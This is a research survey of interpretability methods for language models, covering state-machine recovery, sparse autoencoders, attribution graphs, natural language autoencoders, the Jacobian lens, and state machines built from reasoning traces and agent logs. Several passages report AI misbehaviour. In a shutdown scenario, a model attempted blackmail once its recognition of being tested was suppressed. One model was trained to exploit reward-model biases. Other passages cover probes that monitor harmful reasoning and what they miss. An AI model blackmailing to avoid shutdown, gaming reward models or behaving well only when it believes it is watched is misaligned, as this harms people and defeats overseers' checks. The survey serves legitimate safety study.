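Text depends on many hidden conditions at once, and tracking a probability for every combination of them would take an enormous number of values. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tests whether networks track the conditions separately instead. The researchers ran five hidden processes side by side and turned each combination of outputs into one of 432 tokens, with nothing to indicate that a token had five parts. Each process has three hidden states, so the belief about it takes two numbers. Tracking the five processes separately therefore takes 10 numbers, while tracking all combinations takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Separate tracking loses no information if, once the tokens are known, the state of one process reveals nothing more about the others.

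The transformers tracked the processes separately. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, compared with the 135 that a representation of all combinations would have needed. The directions for different processes were nearly at right angles. Wider networks, with enough room for all 242 numbers, gave similar results, as did a version in which each process depended on the outputs of those before it.

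Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so its beliefs about the five processes become linked, and tracking each process separately loses information. The networks still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% noise they stayed close to 10, and with more noise they slowly came to use more dimensions. The researchers see this as a built-in preference for splitting the world into parts. It could also partly reflect networks' general tendency to learn the simplest regularities first.

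If large language models do the same, a high-level model of one could have several small belief states, each with its own update rule, instead of listing every combination. But the researchers used their prior knowledge of the five processes to find the directions. In a language model, the processes would have to be discovered too.

### Recovering the transition law

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) directly tested whether a state machine can be recovered from such networks. It trained 15 two-layer transformers, five in each of three conditions, on sequences from four-state HMMs with six visible symbols. The transition probabilities were the same in every condition, but the symbols revealed the state less clearly in the harder ones. One of the states emitted its most likely symbol 78% of the time in the easy condition, 45% in the medium one and 24% in the hard one. All 15 networks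 predicted almost as well as an exact Bayesian observer, to within 0.02 nats (a unit of information) per token.

A clustering program sorted the activations into four groups, which were matched to hidden states using labelled examples. Abdullah X then compared the transition probabilities between groups with the true ones on new sequences. The error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

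He also intervened in two ways. First, he swapped activations between two sequences, which should change the output little if both were in the same hidden state and more if they were not. Second, in state forcing, he replaced an activation with the average of one group and measured how far the output was from the symbol probabilities of the intended state.

| Measure (KL divergence) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
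|---|---|---|---|
| Transition error, trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Transition error, shuffled control | 0.379 | 0.355 | about the same as trained |
| Transition error, untrained network | about the same as trained | about 0.270 | about the same as trained |
| Output change, swap within a state | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Output change, swap between states | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| Distance from intended state, no forcing | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.039 |
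| Distance after forcing the right group | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| Distance after forcing a wrong group | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.023 |

Recovering a correct transition law from a network's activations is not enough to show that the network has learned it. In the easy condition, the trained network's activations gave a correct law, but those of an untrained network with random weights gave nearly the same one. This is probably because each symbol almost determines the state, so grouping the activations amounts to grouping the symbols, whose order already contains the law.

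The medium condition provides the best evidence. The trained networks beat the untrained ones with every random seed, though only by 0.049 on average, and the effects of both interventions depended on the state.

In the hard condition, the evidence for a state machine disappeared. Forcing a wrong group worked as well as forcing the right one, and the transition law did no better than the controls. Poor training can't explain this, because the networks still predicted almost perfectly. A probe also identified the hidden state correctly 37.0% of the time, close to the 38.0% that the best possible observer would achieve. The networks did carry information about the hidden state, but it probably varied smoothly, as beliefs do, rather than falling into four groups. The probe's accuracy alone would not have shown that the state machine was wrong.

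A second transition law gave the same pattern, and in the hard condition the recovered law was worse than a random one. Clustering the output of a sparse autoencoder didn't help in any condition. The test also favoured clustering, because the program received the true number of states, which nobody could supply for a language model. Abdullah X makes no claim about models trained on ordinary text.

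### Looking for beliefs in ordinary text

Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so Jerpelea added known ones in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026). Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while a program pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the program had a 5% chance of switching to a neighbouring one. Because Jerpelea knew the ring and Gemma's token probabilities, he could calculate the exact probability that each direction was active, given the text. He then trained a new transformer with 110 million weights on the text alone.

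A linear fit recovered the beliefs from this transformer with an R² of 0.49. It picked the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the exact observer. But a control transformer, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven at random, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. The control had learned to recognise the eight directions, but its training text did not follow the ring. Most of the score therefore came from recognising a pattern in the text, and at most the remaining 0.08 came from information about how the state moves. In text before the first move, where information about the ring doesn't help, the two transformers did equally well.

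Jerpelea also found that plots of average activations can be misleading evidence of transition structure. The average activations for the eight directions lay on a ring in the correct order. But just after a move, the activations still carry traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour of the current one. Averaging therefore pulls neighbours together, which can produce a ring by itself. When Jerpelea used only text before the first move, the ring vanished from the two main axes of variation. A targeted search still found a weaker ring, and the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. He did not test whether changing the activations along this ring alters the output.

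Other researchers have run such interventions on an ordinary language model, though not for hidden states of this kind. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers form a loop. Moving an activation along the loop shifted the output through the days in order, while moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between days that are not adjacent. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that purely linear descriptions of concepts are often inadequate. A linear fit could therefore miss a belief that a model stores along a curve.

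In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B without knowing what the hidden states might be.

1. Take the 16,384 features that a sparse autoencoder found at layer 20.
2. Group features that write to similar parts of the residual stream.
3. Run web text through the model and fit shapes with different numbers of corners, such as triangles, to each group's activity. A triangle could hold a belief about three hidden states.
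4. Keep the groups that fit such a shape well.

Levinson first tried this on a small transformer trained on five hidden processes. The search found all five, with an average R² of 0.61. In Gemma, 13 candidates passed screening, compared with three from groups of randomly chosen features.

A triangle can also appear even if the model represents no belief, because three features that are active in three kinds of text will mark out three corners whether or not the model ever represents a mixture of them. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact. To detect it, he tested whether position inside the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed near the corners or in the interior, and two of those passed in both places. In the listed results, none of the three random groups passed, although a caption in the paper says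 one did.

This is weak evidence. If real and random groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes would fall among the 13 real groups about 29% of the time. The test also compares several features with one, so a group whose features each carried some separate information could outperform a single feature without representing a belief.

The two most promising candidates also have problems. One seems to distinguish third-person, first-person and second-person text. Pushing the activations towards its corners changed the generated text as intended 42% of the time, the best result of any group, though one random group reached 36%. But another language model could hardly recognise text from the second-person corner, and position within the interior of the triangle, where a mixture should matter most, predicted nothing. The other candidate gave the strongest predictions, both near the corners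 and in the interior, but nobody could reliably say what its corners meant.

Levinson calls the findings preliminary because ordinary text has no labels for such hidden states, so there are no correct beliefs to compare with the fitted positions. The search also covered only one layer of one model. None of its tests followed a position from one token to the next, so even confirming a triangle would not establish a transition law.

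## What can current tools read inside the largest language models?

Levinson's search of Gemma had no correct answer to check against, and the same problem arises with every large commercial model. Researchers usually study these models with general-purpose tools that translate activations into labels, words or sentences, rather than starting from a proposed state machine. They then change the activations to test whether the translation was right.

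### Features and attribution graphs

Early studies found that many neurons, the individual numbers that each MLP computes on the way to its output, responded to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites an activation h as a weighted sum of directions,

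h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each direction dᵢ belongs to one of very many "features", and only a few of the weights aᵢ are above zero for any one token. Training makes the sum match h as closely as possible while keeping few features active. Someone then labels each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a related tool, a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates what the MLPs compute. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and its error in approximating the MLPs' outputs was 21.7%.

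The imitation is too rough to stand in for the model. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs of a small 18-layer model with a transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. (They had left out prompts that the model got wrong or was very confident about.) So they build a corrected version for one prompt at a time and draw its computation as an attribution graph:

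1. Run the model on the prompt and record which features are active and how much each token's attention draws on each earlier token.
2. Hold the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their recorded values.
3. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's. The corrected version now matches the model exactly on this prompt.
4. Draw an arrow from each active feature to every later feature it affects. The strength of the arrow is the first feature's activity times the weight between the two, so the arrows entering a feature add up to its total input.
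5. Choose an output token and remove the features and arrows that have little influence on it.
6. Label the remaining features and merge those that play the same role.

Pruning in step 5 typically keeps a tenth of the features and error terms while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20%. The pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. People do most of the labelling and merging by hand, because none of the automatic grouping methods Ameisen and colleagues tried was good enough.

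One of their graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features work out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, others estimate the rough size of the sum, and the two paths combine to give 95. To check this, the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. The model then answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should likewise have given 92, as if adding 6 to 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the two paths but could not fully predict the effects of an intervention.

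The error terms are one reason for such gaps. They have no incoming arrows, so the graph doesn't show where they come from. In one representative graph of the 18-layer model, only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. Attention is another reason. A graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the earlier token. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected the attention patterns, which they had held fixed.

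An exact match on one prompt also doesn't guarantee that the corrected imitation uses the same mechanism as the model. The researchers made the same changes in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The differences grew from layer to layer.

Since each graph covers one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections between features that hold on every prompt. This is difficult because all the features share the residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. When they considered only features active on two-digit additions, most of the connections made sense and gave a more general version of the 36 + 59 graph. This extends the analysis beyond single prompts, though only for a very narrow task.

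Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended this work, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of open models.

### The case for reading neurons directly

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for much of the evidence. Cammarata ran preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

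These figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The neuron's history explains how these detections are related, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might count them as separate jobs. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3, and calls the overall account a working hypothesis.

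Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether short descriptions of neurons predict what the neurons do, which is a better test than asking whether the descriptions sound right. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote the descriptions. Using a description alone, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing the strong activations of removed neurons with values simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

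Tigges and colleagues also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each token raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that this still leaves 320 neurons per layer for every token. inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models therefore have more neurons to read, though each one may be easier to read.

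Whether a neuron seems to represent unrelated concepts can also depend on whether one examines its inputs or its outputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it adds "John". Across the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

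They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent related concepts. So a fact can be readable without being stored in any one place. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

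If these findings hold up, researchers can avoid training a transcoder or sparse autoencoder, which takes a lot of compute and introduces errors. They would still have to work out which combinations of thousands of neurons correspond to a state.

### Turning an activation into a description

Features and neurons give a reader many small labels to put together. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to write a description of the whole activation instead. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

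1. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation.

The verbaliser V and the reconstructor R are trained to minimise the average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖², the squared distance between the original activation h and its reconstruction. The verbaliser learns by trial and error which descriptions lead to good reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns by comparing its output with the original activation. The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

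This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early experiments the score rose while the text turned into gibberish. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on ordinary summaries written by another Claude model, which already gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They also checked whether training had produced a private code between the two parts. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

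The descriptions contain many invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Anyone can check claims about the input by reading the text, but nobody has an equivalent way to check claims about what the model is planning or suspects.

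The descriptions have so far been most useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user spoke Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

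The researchers can also intervene on the model by editing a description. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in that description, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, and some of the new endings were garbled. Replacing the activation with the reconstructed one had no effect on Opus 4.6. These failures are hard to interpret because the description may have been wrong, the reconstruction may have been poor, or the plan may have been stored partly at other layers or tokens.

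Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the autoencoder to AI agents auditing a variant of the model in which the Jacobian lens had found "reward" and "bias". This variant's training had included documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The agents had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited such biases. Agents with the autoencoder could do so without access to the training data. Typically, an agent asked for a recipe, noticed that the model had added chocolate, and found a phrase like "known reward model biases" in the autoencoder's descriptions. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they revealed individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

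This result warrants some caution. The researchers made the verbaliser from a copy of the model they were auditing, so its weights already contained traces of the fictional study, and it may have added knowledge that was not in the activation. An autoencoder trained on a later layer named individual biases but not reward models. When agents could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, searching worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

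A description also does not explain the algorithm that produced the activation. The verbaliser is itself a large network that nobody fully understands. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so researchers normally apply it only to selected tokens.

### Listing the words a model is ready to use

The Jacobian lens is simpler and needs no second language model. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when someone slightly changes each number in an earlier activation. For each layer ℓ, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the average

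J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same token or a later one. E means the average over all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. To read an activation h, the researchers compute J_ℓh, rescale it and convert the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, just as the model does with its final vector. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout.

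The averaging separates a concept from how the model is using it in a particular prompt. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the "spider" direction would make the answer "8" more likely. In most other contexts it would make the word "spider" more likely, so the lens shows "spider".

The readouts make sense mainly in the layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Earlier layers give noise, and the last layers show only the next word. In the layers between, around 25 word directions are active above chance at a typical token. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be formed by combining a few word directions. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10% of its variance, so the lens leaves most of the activation unread.

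The small part it does read has unusual effects. The paper compares this part to the "global workspace" in a theory of the human brain, which holds that many specialised processes run in parallel and only a little information becomes available to all of them. The researchers tested for five properties associated with such a workspace, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Property | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
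| The model can report the contents | Ask it to think of a sport, then swap "soccer" for "rugby" | It says "rugby". In similar swaps, the new word reached the top five candidates 88% of the time |
| Instructions can change them | Ask it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence | "Orange" tops the readout. Telling the model to ignore a concept weakens it but doesn't remove it |
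| Reasoning uses them | Swap "spider" for "ant" in the question about legs | The answer changes from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked on 70% of 50 prompts |
| Many tasks can use the same contents | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about capital, language and continent | All three answers change. Across 16 tasks, 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength |
| Routine processing doesn't need them | Swap "Spanish" for "French" after a Spanish passage | Asked for an author in that language, it names Victor Hugo, but it still continues the passage in Spanish |

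The fourth result is the weakest. Swaps mostly failed when the original concept was faint in the readout before the swap, which was common for number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it stores them in a form that the lens's word directions don't match.

The researchers suppressed the J-space to see which tasks need it. At each token, they removed the ten strongest word directions across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. With the widest band, accuracy fell to almost zero on questions that need an unstated intermediate step, but was essentially unchanged on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at summarising and translating. The researchers describe this as a difference between flexible and automatic processing, but they cannot yet predict which kind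 a new task will need.

They also list several limits of the lens. It can name only concepts with single-token names, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. It gives an unordered list, so a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. Some readouts make no sense to anyone. A behaviour that a model has practised enough might also run entirely outside the J-space, which matters if the behaviour is harmful.

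The comparison with the brain is partial. In global workspace theory, separate processors compete for access to a shared workspace, and information circulates in loops. A transformer makes one pass through its layers for each token, and the researchers did not find clearly separate processors. They take no position on whether language models have experiences.

### How strong the checks are

Swapping "spider" for "ant" is close to an interchange intervention. The high-level model has one intermediate variable, the animal, and predicts the number of legs from it. Parasite features arose because researchers trained a map to produce the results their hypothesis predicted. The lens avoids that problem because researchers compute its directions before choosing a hypothesis.

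The swap could also mislead if the "spider" direction already contained a little of "8", and "ant" a little of "6", because swapping them would then change the answer without any reasoning in between. The researchers tested this by swapping the answers directly at different depths. Swapping the animals worked at layers about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number.

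The researchers also tested the part of the activation that the lens ignores. For 90 prompts, they found a direction for the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, although that part made up only about 10–15% of the direction's variance. Swapping the rest changed the answer as predicted 28% of the time, but only 6% when they held the concept's J-space values fixed, so most of that effect had also passed through the J-space.

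The checks on attribution graphs are narrower. Ameisen and colleagues kept attention fixed while they changed features, so their tests could not reveal mistakes about attention. Results from different tools can also support each other. When a faulty calculator returned 492, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. Natural language autoencoders suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. An attribution graph then showed that features for that earlier answer outweighed those for the calculator's result.

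An intervention can also reveal behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 is told that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs without intervention, but in 13 when the researchers removed the directions for such words. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of the model's good behaviour, though it still refused in most runs after the directions were removed.

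### From contents to transitions

All these tools show either what an activation contains at one token or how the model produced one output token. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in progressively later layers at a single token. None of the tools gives a general rule for how the model's state changes from one token to the next.

Some experiments with the lens follow contents from token to token. When a list changed from animals to colours, colour words dominated the readout after a single colour, though within one category words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them. The switch between categories looks like a change of state with an identifiable trigger. The researchers also found attention heads that carry J-space contents between tokens. When they removed 1% of the heads in the middle layers, the model reported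 a planted concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. These results show part of the mechanism behind transitions, but they don't give a rule for which contents come next in other kinds of text.

The readout itself would probably not work as the state either. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have tracked their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the readout until the researchers asked about the length. Two runs could therefore have the same readout but break the line at different points, the same fault as in the counter's "below 3" label.

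Natural language autoencoders have a similar problem with states that seem to last. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the blackmail scenario was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and found signs of this suspicion less often in the tokens' descriptions than in the model's own writing. Even tokens right next to the written remark had descriptions that didn't mention the suspicion. It may have been present at only a few tokens, or the descriptions may have missed it. Either way, when a description doesn't mention a state, that is poor evidence that the model has left it.

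With its J-space suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did far better on maths problems when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. According to the researchers, this is because the written steps held results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its activations.

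## Can a long reasoning trace or agent run be summarised as a state machine?

The text a model writes is also a record of its progress, and anyone can read it without access to the model's activations. Reasoning models, which are trained to write out their working before they answer, can produce hundreds of sentences on one problem. Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor, leave logs of tens to hundreds of steps. Several research groups have summarised such records as state machines in which each state is a type of step, such as "expressing doubt" or "editing a file".

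### Six kinds of reasoning step

Shahariar, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, divided written reasoning into six states:

- Initialisation: restating the problem.
- Deduction: working out a step from what is already known.
- Augmentation: recalling a fact, trying an example, making a plan or double-checking.
- Uncertainty: expressing doubt.
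- Backtracking: returning to an earlier step or rereading the question.
- Conclusion: giving the final answer.

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, labelled every sentence and, separately, every paragraph. Two people reviewed 10% of the labels, and agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). The researchers then merged repeats, so five deductions in a row became one, and counted how often each state was followed by each of the others.

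The comparison covered three small open models, one of them at two levels of effort, on 30 competition maths problems and 50 science questions. The step counts in the table are averages per problem at the sentence level.

| Model | Maths accuracy | Maths steps | Science accuracy | Science steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 43.3% | 30 | 60% | 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 67% | 216 | 70% | 73 |
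| Phi-4-reasoning | 73.3% | 172 | 72% | 98 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 83.3% | 226 | 68% | 123 |

The transitions differed too. On the science questions, Qwen went from restating the problem to augmentation 90% of the time, compared with 56% for Phi, which more often started deducing straight away. At the paragraph level, gpt-oss-20b at low effort went directly from doubt to a conclusion 22.7% of the time. Shahariar and colleagues think that in good reasoning, doubt leads back to further deduction or checking. That is plausible, but four model settings are too few to show it, and the models differ in size and training. Comparing right and wrong answers from the same model would give better evidence.

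GPT-4o-mini had only six labels to choose from, so it could not have found a state outside those six. The paper still treats the fact that every model moved through the same six states as support for the framework.

The machine also has no memory, so the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Shahariar and colleagues chose this design for simplicity and accept that a machine with memory might be more accurate. On the science questions, Qwen went from deduction to a conclusion 1.6% of the time. The machine therefore gives the second deduction in a trace the same 1.6% chance of being followed by a conclusion as the hundredth, though a model that has checked its answer several times is presumably closer to finishing. Anyone with the labelled traces could test the assumption by comparing early deductions with late ones.

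### Looking for the steps in activations

The 2025 version describes only the text, not the network's internal mechanism. In a revised version for ICML 2026, Shahariar, Shayegani and colleagues report that the states and transitions can also be captured in the model's internal activity. According to a Paper Notes summary of *Modeling Hierarchical Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, this version compares transitions in successful and failed traces, then steers the activations at the ends of sentences towards the more promising states. This raised accuracy on the maths problems by up to 13%.

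A probe that reads a sentence's label from activations could succeed just by recognising words the model has already written, such as "Wait, let me re-read the problem". It would be stronger evidence if the activations predicted the next sentence's label better than the current label does. The higher score from steering shows that the activations affect the answer, but it doesn't confirm the state machine's transition probabilities. To confirm those, researchers would have to push the model into backtracking and check whether the following steps occur as often as the state machine predicts.

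Other researchers derive the states from the model's activations. *Topology of Reasoning* groups the activations from each reasoning step into clusters and draws the model's path between clusters as a graph. Models trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model looped back to earlier clusters about five times per problem, significantly more often than their base models. Some of this could be due to trace length, since a trace with more steps than there are clusters has to revisit some of them.

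*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) comes closer to looking for a real transition model. It takes the activation at the end of each sentence and assumes that the model is always in one of a few hidden regimes. Each regime must persist for some time and determine how the activations change from sentence to sentence. This is stricter than requiring a state to match a human label, because the state has to help predict the network's later activations.

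### How a probe's score moves over a trace

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, followed one property through the whole trace instead of sorting steps into types. They used seven open models with 4 to 32 billion weights. One set of probes predicted whether the final answer would be harmful, and another predicted whether the answer to a maths problem would be wrong. They computed each probe's score at every token and called the resulting curve a probe trajectory.

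Scores based on one token at a time were too unstable to use. On a scale from 0 to 1, they changed by 0.26 on average from each token to the next. The researchers therefore computed the score from the highest value that each of the probe's internal features had reached so far. This raised the average AUROC for harmful answers from 72.0% to 92.5%, but it also means that a feature that was strong only briefly counts until the end of the trace. The score can still fall, as it did when a model moved from a harmful prompt towards a safe answer. But because it summarises the whole trace so far, it doesn't cleanly measure the model's current state.

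The researchers then trained a second classifier on the shape of the curve. The most useful features for detecting harmful answers described where the score settled, while those for maths errors described how much it fluctuated. The two tasks had none of their ten most useful features in common. The shape helped most where the probe alone did badly, adding 21.7 points on average in the 34 combinations of model and data where the harmfulness probe had an AUROC below 70%. For maths, using the shape worked less well when the training and test problems came from different datasets.

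The first 5% of the reasoning was almost as useful as all of it for predicting maths errors. Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that the instability behind these errors starts almost immediately. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) uses similar findings to argue that a decisive part of the computation often happens before it appears in the text. A simpler possibility is that the early scores partly measure how hard the problem is. A model is more likely to get a hard problem wrong, even if it makes the mistake much later.

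In 3% to 12% of cases, the written reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful. A monitor that reads activations would be most valuable for these cases, but the probes caught only about 40% of them at a 5% false-positive rate. Using the shape of the curve made no significant difference.

### Building a machine from agent logs

Agent logs are easier to turn into states than free text because the tools an agent calls have names. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built state machines from twelve public datasets of agents that write code, browse the web, operate a computer or handle customer requests. The example below applies their method to two invented runs of a coding agent.

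1. Replace each message with a symbol for the type of action. The first run becomes ask, search, edit, test, edit, test, submit. The second becomes ask, search, search, edit, submit.
2. Put the runs into a tree in which they share a path until they differ. This tree has 11 states, including the start.
3. Merge all states that follow the same action, so that both states after "test" become one. This leaves six states, one for each type of action and one for the start.
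4. In a large dataset, delete any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

Merging creates loops, so the machine now also accepts a run that edits and tests ten times before submitting. The state is just the last action. Cho and colleagues prove that the method always produces one more state than there are types of action. Their machines had 7 to 43 states because they distinguished 6 to 42 types. The small size therefore reflects how finely they divided the actions, and we can learn little from it about how complicated the agents are. For one coding agent, they had grouped 175 different commands into seven categories.

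To test a machine, the researchers replayed runs that they had not used to build it and measured the share of steps for which it had a transition. That share was at least 0.997 on every dataset. A machine that allowed everything would score 1, but these machines were more selective. On the eight datasets where the researchers checked this most fully, the machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of real runs with the steps shuffled. They rejected only 61% to 98% of runs with a single step missing.

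Cho and colleagues also measured how well the last action predicts the next one, which tests the memoryless assumption. They measured surprise per step in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Across five datasets, surprise averaged 2.44 bits when predictions used only how common each action is, 0.93 when they used the last action, and 0.75 when a model used the last seven actions. So the last action supplies most of the predictable information, but it isn't a complete state, because earlier actions still improve the prediction.

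### Predicting failure

Failed runs fit the state machine just as well as successful ones, so fit predicted failure no better than guessing (AUROC about 0.50). Cho and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on details of each run, such as how often it visited each state, how many errors occurred there and how surprising its transitions were. On a telecom customer-service benchmark, the classifier's AUROC was 0.941, meaning that in a random pair of one failed and one successful run, it gave the failed run the higher risk score about 94% of the time. On the other datasets, AUROC ranged from 0.703 to 0.903.

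The state machine contributes less to these scores than the headline figure suggests. For the coding agent SWE-agent, the same type of classifier scored 0.813 using features organised by state and 0.793 using features of the whole sequence.

Comparing separate machines for successes and failures can also be misleading. SWE-agent's successful runs used 9 of the 25 states, while its failed runs used all 25. The paper describes this as chaotic exploration, but 84% of the runs failed, so the failures had far more chances to include a rare state. The 16 extra states all came from unusual formats in the tools' output. On the customer-service benchmark, successes and failures had machines with the same structure, differing only in how often each transition occurred.

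### One machine for four models

The customer-service benchmark has runs from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same tasks. A single state machine built from all four models' runs replayed each model's new runs with a score of 1.000. Cho and colleagues conclude that, within these tasks, the software around the model (its tools, tasks and prompts) shapes the pattern of behaviour more than the model does.

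The perfect score is not very informative, because a machine built from all four models already contains the transitions that each of them commonly makes. A better test is to build the machine from one model's runs and replay another's on it. The average scores on this test were 0.962 for airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom. These are still high, so the four models followed much the same routes.

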